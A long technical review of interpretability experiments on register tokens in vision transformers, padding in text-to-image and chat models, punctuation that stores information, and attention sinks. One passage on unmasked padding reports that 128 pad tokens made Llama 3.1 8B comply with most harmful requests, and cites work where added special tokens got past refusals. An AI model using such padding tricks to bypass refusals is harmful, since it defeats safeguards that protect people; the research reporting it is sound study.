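| Mean | 62.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 0.999 |
| Matched noise | 62.0% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 0.998 |
| Shuffle | 62.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 0.998 |

No plausible replacement changed any result by more than about a point, and the base models showed the same pattern. In DINOv3-B, for example, replacing the registers with zeros cut classification accuracy from 73.3% to 36.8%, while all three plausible replacements gave 73.4%. On these tasks, the models depend on the presence of their registers but not noticeably on their content.

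Mean ablation gave the same result as the shuffle and avoids two of its problems. The shuffle exchanges registers within a batch, so if a batch held many images of the same class, the donor's registers would often indicate the right answer. A random shuffle also leaves an average of one image per batch with its own registers. Computing the mean from 100 images instead of 5,000 changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

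Parodi and colleagues cite the patch similarities as evidence that the replacements changed the model's internal states. This is convincing for DINOv2, where a similarity of 0.952 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. In DINOv3 the angle is below 4 degrees, so the patches hardly changed. This doesn't undermine the conclusion, because it means that DINOv3's patches get very little image-specific information from their registers.

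### How much the controls show

To test whether zeroing any four tokens would do the same damage, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random patches. This lowered classification by at most 1 point in the small models and 2.3 points in the base models, so four vectors of zeros are not harmful in every position. But in the small DINOv2, 17.9% of the class token's last-layer attention goes to the registers, while four random patches out of 256 can receive only about 1.3% between them. A fairer comparison would zero four patches that receive as much attention as the registers. It would show whether registers are special or whether zeroing any heavily attended tokens does as much damage.

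Their other control replaces the class token with the mean, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. This drop is expected, because the classifier then reads the same vector for every input and can do no better than chance. They take the result as a sign that insensitivity to replacement is specific to registers. The control confirms that mean ablation can expose content dependence, but it provides little evidence about how registers compare with tokens that no classifier reads.

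In the small DINOv2 model without registers, zeroing the class token lowered segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7%, even though segmentation uses only patches. With registers, zeroing it lowered segmentation only from 71.3% to 70.7%. Parodi and colleagues conclude that patches depend on the class token in a model without registers, and that registers protect them from this dependence.

That conclusion rests on zero ablation, which gave misleading results for registers. *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, an earlier blog post about the same experiments, reports that in the model without registers, the class token receives 20% to 36% of the patches' attention throughout. The class token is therefore overloaded, since it is the source of the label and also receives much of the patches' attention. The patches may need the information it holds, or they may only need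 it to be in a typical state. Mean-ablating the class token and measuring segmentation would distinguish these possibilities, but Parodi and colleagues report only classification for that intervention.

### What breaks when the registers are zero

The damage from zeroing registers spreads through attention. Parodi and colleagues compared the attention weights with and without each intervention, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, the divergence was 0.177 when the registers were zeroed and 0.001 when they were replaced with their mean values. The divergence grew from layer to layer, as expected if each layer passes a distorted state to the next.

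Brain researchers have run into the same problem. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. When surgeons removed it by suction, monkeys had trouble relearning which objects brought a reward. When researchers killed its cells with a toxin that spares the nerve fibres passing through it, monkeys relearned normally. Cutting only a strip of those fibres caused the same deficit as suction. The suction had interrupted connections between other regions, and researchers had attributed the resulting deficit to the loss of the cortex itself.

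Zeroing registers may be misleading for much the same reason, since it disturbs how all the other tokens exchange information. But even the cleaner lesion in monkeys caused a deficit. Animals with either kind of damage did not lower their preference for a food after eating their fill of it, so the region does have a function of its own. Registers could likewise contain something that matters for a task nobody has tried yet. Parodi and colleagues mention learning from a few examples and image generation as open cases.

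Parodi and colleagues also tested only the small and base sizes. Lappe and Giese had found that registers hardly influence the class token's output at those sizes, so a null result was most likely there. Shuffling the registers of DINOv2-G would be a much harder test.

### Decodable but unnecessary

The registers of these models do contain information about the image. In the small DINOv3, a probe on the third register alone identified the right ImageNet class 50.1% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the class token. But shuffling shows that the model doesn't read the class from the register. When the register holds the class of another image, the model still gives the right answer as often as before, as in case B of the three-case example. A researcher who knew only that the probe succeeded and that performance collapsed under zeroing would have good reason to think that the model reads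 the class from the register.

The blog post nonetheless advises people who use these models to include the registers among their features, because they are "load-bearing". That doesn't follow, since a component can be necessary for the network's computation without adding anything useful to its output. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding the registers to a classifier's input gave no improvement over the class token and the average patch alone. The class information in the registers seems to duplicate what the class token already has.

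Parodi and colleagues also report that DINOv3's classification depends on registers only in the last two layers, although attention to them builds up from the middle layers. This timing calls for caution because classification from the class token is close to chance until about layer 8 even in the unmodified model, so zeroing the registers can't lower it much in the earlier layers.

### A double dissociation that wasn't one

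The blog post presents its results as a double dissociation between the class token and the registers, a term from the study of brain damage. Bell and Bultitude define it as finding that damage to one area impairs function A but not function B, while damage to a different area impairs B but not A. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

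Both halves are necessary. If a lesion impairs A and spares B, A may simply be the more demanding task, and any damage at all would affect it first. A second lesion with the opposite pattern rules this out, because A can't be both more and less fragile than B. The small DINOv3 gives these results:

| Intervention | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zero the class token | 0.1% | 78.5% |
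| Zero the registers | 25.4% | 47.6% |

The second row shows a single dissociation, but the harm to classification was guaranteed because the classifier reads the token that the researchers erased. For a double dissociation, zeroing the registers would have to harm segmentation and leave classification near 62%. Instead, it harmed segmentation, classification and correspondence. The blog post says that register zeroing "impairs everything", as one would expect from general disruption, whatever the registers are for.

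The post also gets one detail of the method wrong. According to the post, the researchers zeroed tokens at the final layer. Erasing the registers after the final layer couldn't affect the class token or the patches, because no later layer would use them. The post's results are the same as those in the later paper, where the registers were replaced after every block, so the researchers presumably obtained them that way.

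Retrieval comes closer to a double dissociation. In the small DINOv2 with registers, zeroing the class token reduced retrieval from 99.6% to 0.1% and barely affected segmentation, whereas zeroing the registers lowered segmentation by 9.6 points and retrieval by only 0.6. This strictly meets the definition, but the evidence is weak. The unmodified model is almost perfect at retrieval, so the task may be too easy to reveal moderate damage to the class token. Classification, which uses the same token, fell by 18.9 points when the registers were zeroed. More importantly, the segmentation loss disappears under mean, noise and shuffle ablation, so it doesn't show that segmentation uses the registers' content.

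Even a clean double dissociation wouldn't establish what a component does. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes the long-standing criticism that inferring function from a double dissociation assumes a brain made of separate modules. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated an early processor running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, but some transistors were necessary for only one game. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders form a double dissociation, but each is part of a simple circuit, such as one for adding numbers, that isn't specific to any game.

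### Removing features instead of tokens

Varma and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion about the same small DINOv2 with registers. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, $f_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active for this state, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero. Researchers hope each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as fur or a wheel.

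Varma and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on different groups of tokens at layer 8. They then set the five most active features to zero, put the resulting vector back into the model, and measured how much the similarity between the modified and original representations dropped. They did the same with the five least active features.

| Tokens | Drop, top five features | Drop, bottom five features |
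|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches (model without registers) | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens (model without registers) | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens (model with registers) | 7.86% | 7.39% |

They conclude that register features are about 150 times as important for stable representations as the features of high-norm patches. But if those five features were so important, removing the five least active ones should have done far less damage.

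The likely explanation is that the modified vector differs from the original in two ways. If $S$ is the set of removed features, then

$$x - x_{\text{ablated}} = \underbrace{(x - \hat x)}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j}_{\text{removed features}}$$

The error is present even when $S$ is empty. It was large for registers, where the reconstruction's cosine similarity with the original was about 0.63. At that similarity, the squared error is at least $1 - 0.63^2$, or about 60%, of the original's squared length, however the reconstruction is scaled.

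The number of active features makes the comparison even harder to interpret. According to the paper's summary of its training runs, six features are active for each token. If the bottom five come from these six, they share four features with the top five. If they come from the inactive features, they are already zero, so removing them changes nothing and the whole 47.05% is reconstruction error. In that case, the top five features account for only 1.12 points of the drop.

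Varma and colleagues describe no control for reconstruction error. They compared the modified model with the original one, and mention neither a run with the plain reconstruction nor a step that adds the error back. Delisle and Tan (2026) include such a control in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They measure a feature's importance relative to a model that already contains the full reconstruction, and separately report how much inserting the reconstruction degrades the model.

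Even that control isn't always enough. In language models where a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the hidden states, Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders often rebuild this direction from several features whose other components cancel. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and does damage unrelated to anything the feature represents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained on the same data. Registers could have the same problem if they share a large constant part, but nobody has measured this for Varma and colleagues' autoencoders.

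Cosine similarity also ignores errors in length. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that a standard autoencoder reconstructed the quarter of tokens with the largest norms at 9.5 times their correct length. This result also comes from a language model, so length errors are only a possible additional problem here.

Bad reconstructions aren't harmful everywhere, which is a good objection to blaming everything on reconstruction. The autoencoder for high-norm patches was about equally inaccurate, also at 0.63, but inserting its output caused a drop of only 0.31%. However, these "high-norm" patches may well have been fairly ordinary, and zeroing four random patches in the small DINOv2 also did little damage. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% with the largest norms, about six per image, in a model smaller than those in which Darcet and colleagues found true outliers. The difference between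 48.17% and 0.31% then fits the view that registers are positions where the model is unusually sensitive to an implausible state.

### The second register

Reconstruction error can't explain another result, because the experiment used no autoencoder. Varma and colleagues replaced the registers with a mean, one at a time. Similarity fell by only about 0.01 with one register replaced, but abruptly, by about 0.50, with two. They infer that the registers act as a shared buffer that can tolerate the loss of one register but not two.

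Redundancy of this kind does occur. *How to think about activation patching* gives the example of a circuit that works if either A or B works, so ablating one alone has no effect. But redundancy can't reconcile the two studies, because Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers of the same model with means in nearly every layer, and patch similarity fell by only 0.041.

| | Parodi and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
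|---|---|---|
| Model | Small DINOv2 with registers, among others | Small DINOv2 with registers |
| Where they intervened | After every block from block 1 | Layer 8 |
| Mean | Dataset average for each layer, from 5,000 images | Not specified |
| Outcome measures | Patch similarity and accuracy on tasks | Representation similarity and attention maps |
| Drop in similarity under mean ablation | 0.041 with all four registers | About 0.50 with two |

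The difference in layers doesn't explain the discrepancy, because intervening in more layers should do more damage, not less. The outcome measures differ, but a drop in similarity appears in both. A drop in similarity is also not the same as a loss of ability. Zeroing this model's registers lowered patch similarity by 0.395 but segmentation by only 9.6 points. Varma and colleagues found a drop close in size to the one Parodi and colleagues got from zeros, which suggests that the "mean" Varma and colleagues used was an implausible state for at least one register.

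That could happen if they averaged over all the registers together, because the four aren't interchangeable. The blog post reports that in the final layer of this model, the second register has a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the others, while the others have similarities of 0.47 to 0.62 with each other. If all four have equal length and the other three have a similarity of 0.55 to each other, the mean of all four has a similarity of 0.78 with each of those three but only 0.47 with the second. The mean would therefore be a tolerable substitute for any register except the second.

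The second register also receives most of the attention that the class token gives to registers, 16.1% out of 17.9% for all four. Zeroing it alone lowered classification performance by 4.9 points, while zeroing any other single register lowered it by less than 0.2. If Varma and colleagues replaced the registers in numerical order, the abrupt drop may have come when they reached the second one, and may have had little to do with how many they had replaced. This is a guess, but it is easy to check.

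### An experiment that would settle it

Both groups used a publicly available model, and Parodi and colleagues needed only 12 to 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card for their whole study. A decisive experiment would run the following conditions on the same images, at layer 8 alone and then in every layer, and measure both patch similarity and task accuracy for each:

| Condition | What it would show |
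|---|---|
| Insert the plain reconstruction $\hat x$ | If similarity already drops by about 47%, the feature removals explain almost nothing |
| Subtract the top five features from the original, $x - \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,d_j$ | The effect of the features without the reconstruction error |
| Replace the top five activations with those from another image and keep the rest of $x$ | Whether the model needs what these features say about this image |
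| Replace each of the 15 possible combinations of registers with each register's own mean | Whether the number of registers matters, or only whether the second is among them |
| Repeat this with one mean pooled over all four registers | Whether the way of averaging caused the abrupt drop |

Exchanging activations between images is the most important condition, because subtracting features can itself put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. If subtraction did much damage and exchange did none, the features would carry something that must be present in the registers for every image, and the two studies would agree. If exchange also lowered classification or segmentation performance, some image-specific content would matter, and we would need to explain why shuffling the whole register didn't reveal it.

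## Padding and punctuation used as storage

The registers of small image models hold information that the models hardly use. Padding tokens and punctuation marks pose the opposite risk, because researchers tend to assume that these tokens hold nothing. Su and colleagues, for example, include low information content in their description of attention sinks. They are right about a fixed start token in a causal model, because that token can't attend to the prompt. But a padding token or a comma that comes after the words can attend to them, and only experiments can show whether it holds any information.

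### Replacing padding with clean pads

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of hidden states, which guide a diffusion model as it turns random noise into a picture over several steps. The encoder takes a fixed number of tokens, so the software adds padding tokens to short prompts. Language models normally mask padding, but in text-to-image models it can take part in the computation like any other token.

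Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, tested whether six such models use their padding. They first ran each encoder on a prompt that consisted only of padding, which gave them "clean" pads without any information from a user. Then they mixed these with the states from a real prompt $x$:

$$E_{\text{words}} = [\,\text{words}(x),\ \text{clean pads}\,], \qquad E_{\text{pads}} = [\,\text{clean pads},\ \text{pads}(x)\,]$$

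If the model needs the real prompt's padding, $E_{\text{words}}$ should produce a different picture. If that padding holds the prompt's content, $E_{\text{pads}}$, which contains no words, should still produce a matching picture.

Clean pads are a better replacement than zeros because the encoder produces such states. But a pad that follows a sentence may differ from a pad among other pads in ways unrelated to the sentence's meaning. A changed picture under $E_{\text{words}}$ is therefore weaker evidence of storage than a matching picture under $E_{\text{pads}}$, which the model could hardly produce unless the padding held information about that prompt.

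The test used 500 new prompts with ten random seeds each, so every model produced 5,000 images per condition. Toker and colleagues evaluated the images with CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches a text or another image, and KID, which measures how far a set of images is from the set the model normally produces. A lower KID means the sets are closer.

KID can't detect storage by itself. If someone gave every prompt another prompt's padding, and the model generated what that padding described, every picture would be wrong for its prompt. But the set as a whole would hardly change, so KID would stay near zero. Since a low KID shows only that the pictures look normal, the CLIP score is needed to check that they match their prompts.

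### Padding that the encoder ignores or fills

The table gives the KID for five of the models. A frozen text encoder keeps the same weights while the diffusion model learns to use its output.

| Model | Text encoder | KID, words only | KID, padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
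| LDM | Trained on image generation | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained on image generation | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In the three models with frozen encoders, clean pads worked as well as the real ones. Images generated from the padding alone matched their prompts hardly better than images generated from an empty prompt. These encoders evidently store nothing useful in their padding.

LLaMA-UNet, which joins Meta's LLaMA language model to an image generator, did the reverse. Its padding alone produced images that were closer to normal, and matched the prompts better by CLIP score, than those from the words alone. The words alone also did fairly well by CLIP score, so much of the prompt's content must be stored in both. A researcher who removed each separately would see a modest loss of prompt content each time and might underrate both.

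Toker and colleagues attribute the difference to training. An encoder can learn to store information in padding if it receives feedback about the images, which a frozen encoder never does. The five models differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for this explanation. Toker and colleagues ran a better test on LLaMA-UNet alone, whose encoder had learned image generation through LoRA, a small set of added weights that can be scaled down after training. As they scaled these weights down, fewer of the padding tokens produced recognisable content in their example images.

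The content in the padding was also concentrated near the prompt. Images generated from the first fifth of LLaMA-UNet's padding had a CLIP score of 0.30, against 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third. Toker and colleagues suggest that causal masking or the position encoding is responsible. The mask can't be the whole reason, since it lets every padding token after the prompt attend to every word in it.

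### Why testing the encoder alone would have missed FLUX

FLUX's diffusion model can write information into the padding after the text encoder has run. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, image patches read from text states that stay the same throughout. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text tokens and image patches attend to each other and all of them change, so an empty pad can take up information in one block and pass it on in a later one. The encoder test inserts clean pads only once, after the encoder, and the diffusion model can then refill them. FLUX appears to ignore its padding in this test, with a KID of 0.01, but we would expect that result whether or not the diffusion model uses the pads for storage.

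Attention maps gave a first hint that FLUX uses its padding tokens. Many of them had high attention weights with the main objects in the picture, while in Stable Diffusion XL only the words and the end-of-text token did. Because a token can receive high attention weight without its content being used, Toker and colleagues ran a second intervention that replaced the padding tokens' states before every attention block at every diffusion step. Parodi and colleagues overwrote registers after every block for the same reason.

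| Text states of FLUX left in place | CLIP similarity to the prompt | CLIP similarity to the normal image |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| First fifth of the padding | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Second fifth of the padding | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| None (clean pads throughout) | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Two unrelated images have a similarity of about 0.46, so that is the baseline. Above it, the padding alone recovers (0.72 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 48%, of the similarity to the normal image, and the words alone recover 83%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some of the information in the padding is also available from the words.

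FLUX can depict the right things without its padding, as the images' similarity to the prompt is 0.33 with or without it. But the images lose visual detail when the padding is removed. For a prompt about a cozy living room with a raccoon asleep on the couch, FLUX produced a cozy picture from the padding alone, but it didn't match the scene well. Toker and colleagues conclude that the words carry the meaning and the padding adds visual information. The numbers are consistent with that, but the evidence for this division is mostly examples.

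The "clean" replacement pads may also have contained image information. They came from a second diffusion run, which used the all-padding prompt and generated its own picture at the same time. In FLUX, pads exchange information with the picture, so the replacement pads may have held traces of that second picture. Part of the drop from 1.00 to 0.91 could then come from what the replacement added. Taking the pads from a run on the same prompt with a different random seed would help, since they would hold the right prompt but the wrong picture.

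Padding that stores visual detail in FLUX has one known function. Filling a sequence to its full length doesn't count as a second function in the sense used so far, because it doesn't affect the output. Whether this padding is overloaded remains open, but a researcher who assumes it has no function will still misread the model.

### Unmasked padding in language models

Programmers sometimes forget to pass the mask that makes a language model ignore its padding. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this mistake in ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families by putting up to 128 padding tokens in front of each prompt and letting the model treat them as real input.

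Four or more padding tokens made the answers of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and a small Qwen model much worse. When asked whether it was human, Llama 2 7B answered normally with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight, and produced gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models' answers hardly got worse and sometimes improved.

Llama 3.1 8B kept producing fluent text when pads were added in front, but its refusals and social biases changed. It refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 pads, but complied with 77.5% of them with 128. The biases didn't shift in a consistent direction. Bias fell on questions about age as pads were added, while on ambiguous questions about physical appearance it rose up to 16 pads and then fell. When asked which of two relatives was uncomfortable with a phone, the model gave each of the three possible answers at some number of pads.

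The pads can't have stored anything about the prompt, because they came before it and so have the same hidden states for every request, as a fixed start token does. In text-to-image models, by contrast, the pads come after the words. The shift in position is also an unlikely cause, because all three families use rotary encoding, where only the distance between tokens matters. The two main remaining explanations are that the pads may add their own constant vectors to every later token, or that they may displace the start token from the first position and so disturb the attention that normally goes there.

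Himelstein and colleagues compared only different numbers of padding tokens. A run with 128 copies of another meaningless token would show whether the effect is specific to padding. The paper cites related work in which adding other special tokens to harmful prompts also got past a model's refusals, which makes a padding-specific effect less likely.

### When a pad stands for "nothing"

These results matter for any method that uses a padding token to represent the absence of something. A simple attribution method, for instance, replaces a word $w$ with a pad and records how much the output $f$ changes. The score then has two parts:

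$$f(x) - f(x_{w \to \text{pad}}) = \underbrace{f(x) - f(x_{-w})}_{\text{losing the word}} + \underbrace{f(x_{-w}) - f(x_{w \to \text{pad}})}_{\text{gaining a pad}}$$

Here $x_{-w}$ is the input with the word deleted. In the film-review example, deleting "superb" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60. If an unmasked pad lowers it by another 0.15 in any position, "superb" gets a score of 0.50 instead of 0.35, and "the" gets a score of 0.15 even if deleting it would change nothing. Masking the pad removes nearly all of the second part, the pad's effect, but may leave a gap in the positions.

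A second problem, in text-to-image models, is that the other pads may hold a copy of the word. Toker and colleagues warn that many methods for editing and analysing images assume that the information about a subject is in that subject's own token. Suppose someone encodes "a cat on a sofa" with LLaMA-UNet and then overwrites the state of "cat" with a clean pad. The remaining pads were encoded together with the word, so they may still contain information about the cat. If a cat appears in the picture anyway, that doesn't show that the model didn't use the word. Replacing the word before encoding avoids this problem, but also changes the states of other tokens.

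### Sentiment at commas and periods

Unlike padding, punctuation is part of the text and carries information for the reader. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that several early models stored information about sentiment at commas. The largest model, Pythia-2.8b, had 2.8 billion parameters, so the paper's numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but its experiments are still among the most careful on punctuation.

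In one task, two people love or hate parties, both get an invitation, and the model must predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. The attention heads that gathered the answer attended mainly to the comma after the relevant preference, as in "John hates parties,". The comma still stood out when Tigges and colleagues weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, a method proposed by Kobayashi and colleagues, so these heads were probably taking information from the comma rather than putting unneeded attention there.

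They then inserted value vectors from a story with the opposite preference and held all attention weights fixed, so that the heads couldn't shift attention to other tokens. They measured the outcome as the difference between the logits for "excited" and "nervous".

| Value vectors taken from the opposite story | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including commas | −75% |
| The words before the commas | −38% |
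| The two commas only | −37% |

The commas therefore contributed about as much as the words that express the preference. Disruption alone can't easily explain this result, because the replacement came from a normal input with the opposite content.

Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant sentences after each preference and compared the effect of changing the period with the effect of changing the phrase before it. The ratio of the period's effect to the phrase's rose from 0.29 with no added tokens to 0.63 with 10, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This could mean that the model depends more on punctuation as distance grows, but the ratio would also rise if only the phrase's effect shrank. For example, if the phrase's effect fell from 40 to 10 while the period's stayed near 11.5, the ratio would rise from 0.29 to 1.15.

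The test on more natural text used one-sentence film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. The interventions either removed only the direction that encodes sentiment from the commas' hidden states or replaced those states entirely with the average comma state.

| Intervention | Drop in logit difference | Drop in accuracy, from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 points |
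| Remove it at commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Replace commas with the average comma | 17% | 19 points |
| Remove random directions at every token | Under 1% | Under 1 point |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the model's use of the sentiment direction runs through commas. The share is 47% by accuracy (18 out of 38) but only 25% by logit difference. Accuracy changes only when a review crosses the line between positive and negative, so a moderate loss can look large if many reviews were near that line.

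The last two interventions on commas have very similar effects, although one removes a single direction and the other removes everything that varies from comma to comma. So for this task, the commas seem to provide mostly sentiment. But commas may not be special, because in a causal language model any word after "superb" can carry its sentiment, and in a simpler task, GPT-2 small collected it at the word "movie". Averaging the activations at an equal number of ordinary words would show how much of the effect is specific to punctuation.

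Removing punctuation is a common way to clean up attention data, but it can discard information that a model stores at commas. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that punctuation in NLLB-200, a translation model, receives attention in proportion to its frequency in the training text. The paper recommends leaving such tokens out of any analysis that uses attention weights. This is sensible if the attention reflects only how common a mark is, but in Pythia it would discard a position from which the model reads part of its answer.

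### Zeroing the punctuation in a reasoning task

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) asked whether models need punctuation to reason. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on short puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models had to answer True, False or Unknown, and all three got at least 93% right.

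The next experiment sets hidden states to zero, one layer at a time. Punctuation counts as necessary in a layer if accuracy collapses when the hidden states of periods and question marks are zeroed, and as sufficient if accuracy stays high when all the other hidden states are zeroed.

| Model | Sufficient | Both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Layers 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 layers |
| DeepSeek | First and last layer | 1 of 24 layers (the first) |
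| Gemma | Layers 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The result for GPT-2 may be weaker evidence that punctuation stores the facts than it appears. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in all five of those layers. Their example puzzle ends with the question mark, and they mention no text after it. If nothing follows, the model produces its answer from the question mark's position, which is also the only position that can attend to the whole puzzle. Erasing the question mark in a late layer would then have to ruin the answer, just as erasing the class token ruined classification in the image models, and a word in the same place would probably have been as important.

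DeepSeek and Gemma complicate this explanation. If they took their answers from the question mark, erasing both marks in their late layers would make them give the same answer to every puzzle, but the erasure did not make them fail. They must get the answer from some other token, perhaps because their input format ends differently. If so, the contrast between the models may depend more on where the prompt ends than on how each one uses punctuation.

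### The "dilution" effect

The results at layer 4 of GPT-2 are the clearest sign that zeroing itself caused some of the damage. Accuracy was high when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but low when only the periods were zeroed, even though the question mark and all the words were then intact. The question mark's state evidently contained enough to answer the puzzle, so the model can't have failed because it lacked the information in the periods.

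Chauhan and colleagues propose that the other tokens dilute the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the periods, and left one in fifteen, one in five, half, or four in five of the other tokens intact. Accuracy fell gradually as they left more of the other tokens intact.

Something like case C, the worked example with a rest position, would produce this pattern. Suppose that a later head at the question mark chooses between one period with a score of 5 and 30 words with a score of 0 each. Normally the words receive $30/(e^5 + 30)$, or 17%, of the attention. Leaving out bias terms, a zeroed token has a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Zeroing the period then gives the following shares to words that still have something to contribute:

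| Words left intact | Share of the attention |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 97% |
| Four in five | 77% |
| Half | 48% |
| One in five | 19% |
| One in fifteen | 6% |

The head takes in about as much from the words as it normally would when one word in five is intact, and almost six times as much when all of them are. On this account, the periods matter in layer 4 because they keep attention away from the words, and a researcher who zeroed them would wrongly conclude that they stored the facts.

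The calculation doesn't explain all of these data. The question mark alone suffices in layer 4, but the question mark and the periods together do not. The question mark also stops being sufficient in layers 5 and 6, although a hidden state normally accumulates information from one layer to the next. Neither should happen if accuracy measured how much information remained. GPT-2's later layers probably behave erratically when a sequence consists mostly of zeros.

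### Swapping a period between two puzzles

In another experiment, which did not use zeros, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first period of one puzzle, after "Dave is nice", with the state at the first period of another, after "Ben is purple". They then asked the model whether Ben is purple. If the model answered as if Ben had been mentioned, it must have used information stored at the period.

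In GPT-2, this worked best in layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate was just above 20% in most layers but jumped to about 60% in layer 4. It had little effect in Gemma. When the researchers swapped the words of the first sentence and left the period unchanged, the success rate in GPT-2 and DeepSeek was high in the earliest layers and had dropped by about layer 4. The simplest explanation is that these models copy the fact from the words to the period in the first few layers and then read it from there.

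The two experiments therefore point to different layers. In DeepSeek, zeroing gave no sign that punctuation mattered in layer 4, where the swap worked best. Both results can be right, because a model that stores the same fact in two places can work without one copy and still use a new fact inserted there. The swap is the better test of storage, because zeroing at most tests whether the model needs that storage.

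The success rate doesn't always distinguish transferring a new fact from destroying the original one, though. It counts how often the model gives the answer that would be right for the other puzzle, and sometimes that answer is Unknown. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer changes from True to Unknown, so a swap that only destroyed the original fact would count as a success. Separately reporting the questions with a new positive answer, like the one about Ben, would isolate the transfer.

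It is unclear why Gemma differs. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be its context window, which is longer than GPT-2's, or its training by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Fine-tuning could also explain the difference. They updated all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA for the other two models, and LLaMA-UNet shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to store information in tokens it had used less before. DeepSeek's result is some evidence against this explanation, since DeepSeek was also fine-tuned with LoRA and still responded to the swap.

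### Catch, tag, release

A third line of work studies what a sink does to the tokens that attend to it. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) compares the process to the way biologists track fish by tagging them. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens and tags them by adding the same vector to each. The tokens keep this vector in their hidden states, and later layers can use it to pick out the group. Catching and tagging are broadcast, while picking out the group requires a later component to read the vector.

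Their demonstration is a task in which a two-layer model must average the numbers that come after a separator. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, with a large $s$. Take the sequence 0.5, 0.9, separator, 0.2, 0.4, with $s = 10$:

1. **Catch.** In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. It is 10 between any number and the separator but at most 1.36 between 0.4 and another number. The two numbers after the separator therefore give it more than 99.9% of their attention. The earlier numbers can't see it.
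2. **Tag.** The separator's value vector is $(0, 10)$. Adding it turns the later numbers into roughly $(0.2, 9)$ and $(0.4, 9)$, while the earlier ones become $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0)$.
3. **Use of the tag.** In the second layer, the last token can score every token by the product of their second coordinates. That gives about 81 for tagged tokens and 0 for the others, so the model averages 0.2 and 0.4 and outputs 0.3.

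The separator marks a boundary here and stores nothing, because its state is the same in every sequence. If a researcher zeroed its value vector in the first layer, the output would drop to almost 0, which might suggest that the separator held the average. But inserting the separator's value vector from another sequence would leave the output at 0.3.

The theorem behind this example proves that a particular choice of weights solves the task as $s$ grows. It does not prove that every solution must work this way. The final version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, adds that the mechanism also emerges through training on a minimal task.

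Zhang and colleagues studied Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model. In one head in layer 3, some later tokens attended to one sink and the rest to another. The head's outputs clustered according to which sink each token attended to, and the clusters were still visible in layer 17. This is good evidence that attending to these sinks was not a no-op, since near-zero value vectors can't separate outputs into clusters. But the persistence of the clusters is weak evidence that the model uses them, because information added to the hidden states stays there unless something cancels it. Tokens that attend to the same sink also tend to come from the same stretch of text, which could itself keep them clustered.

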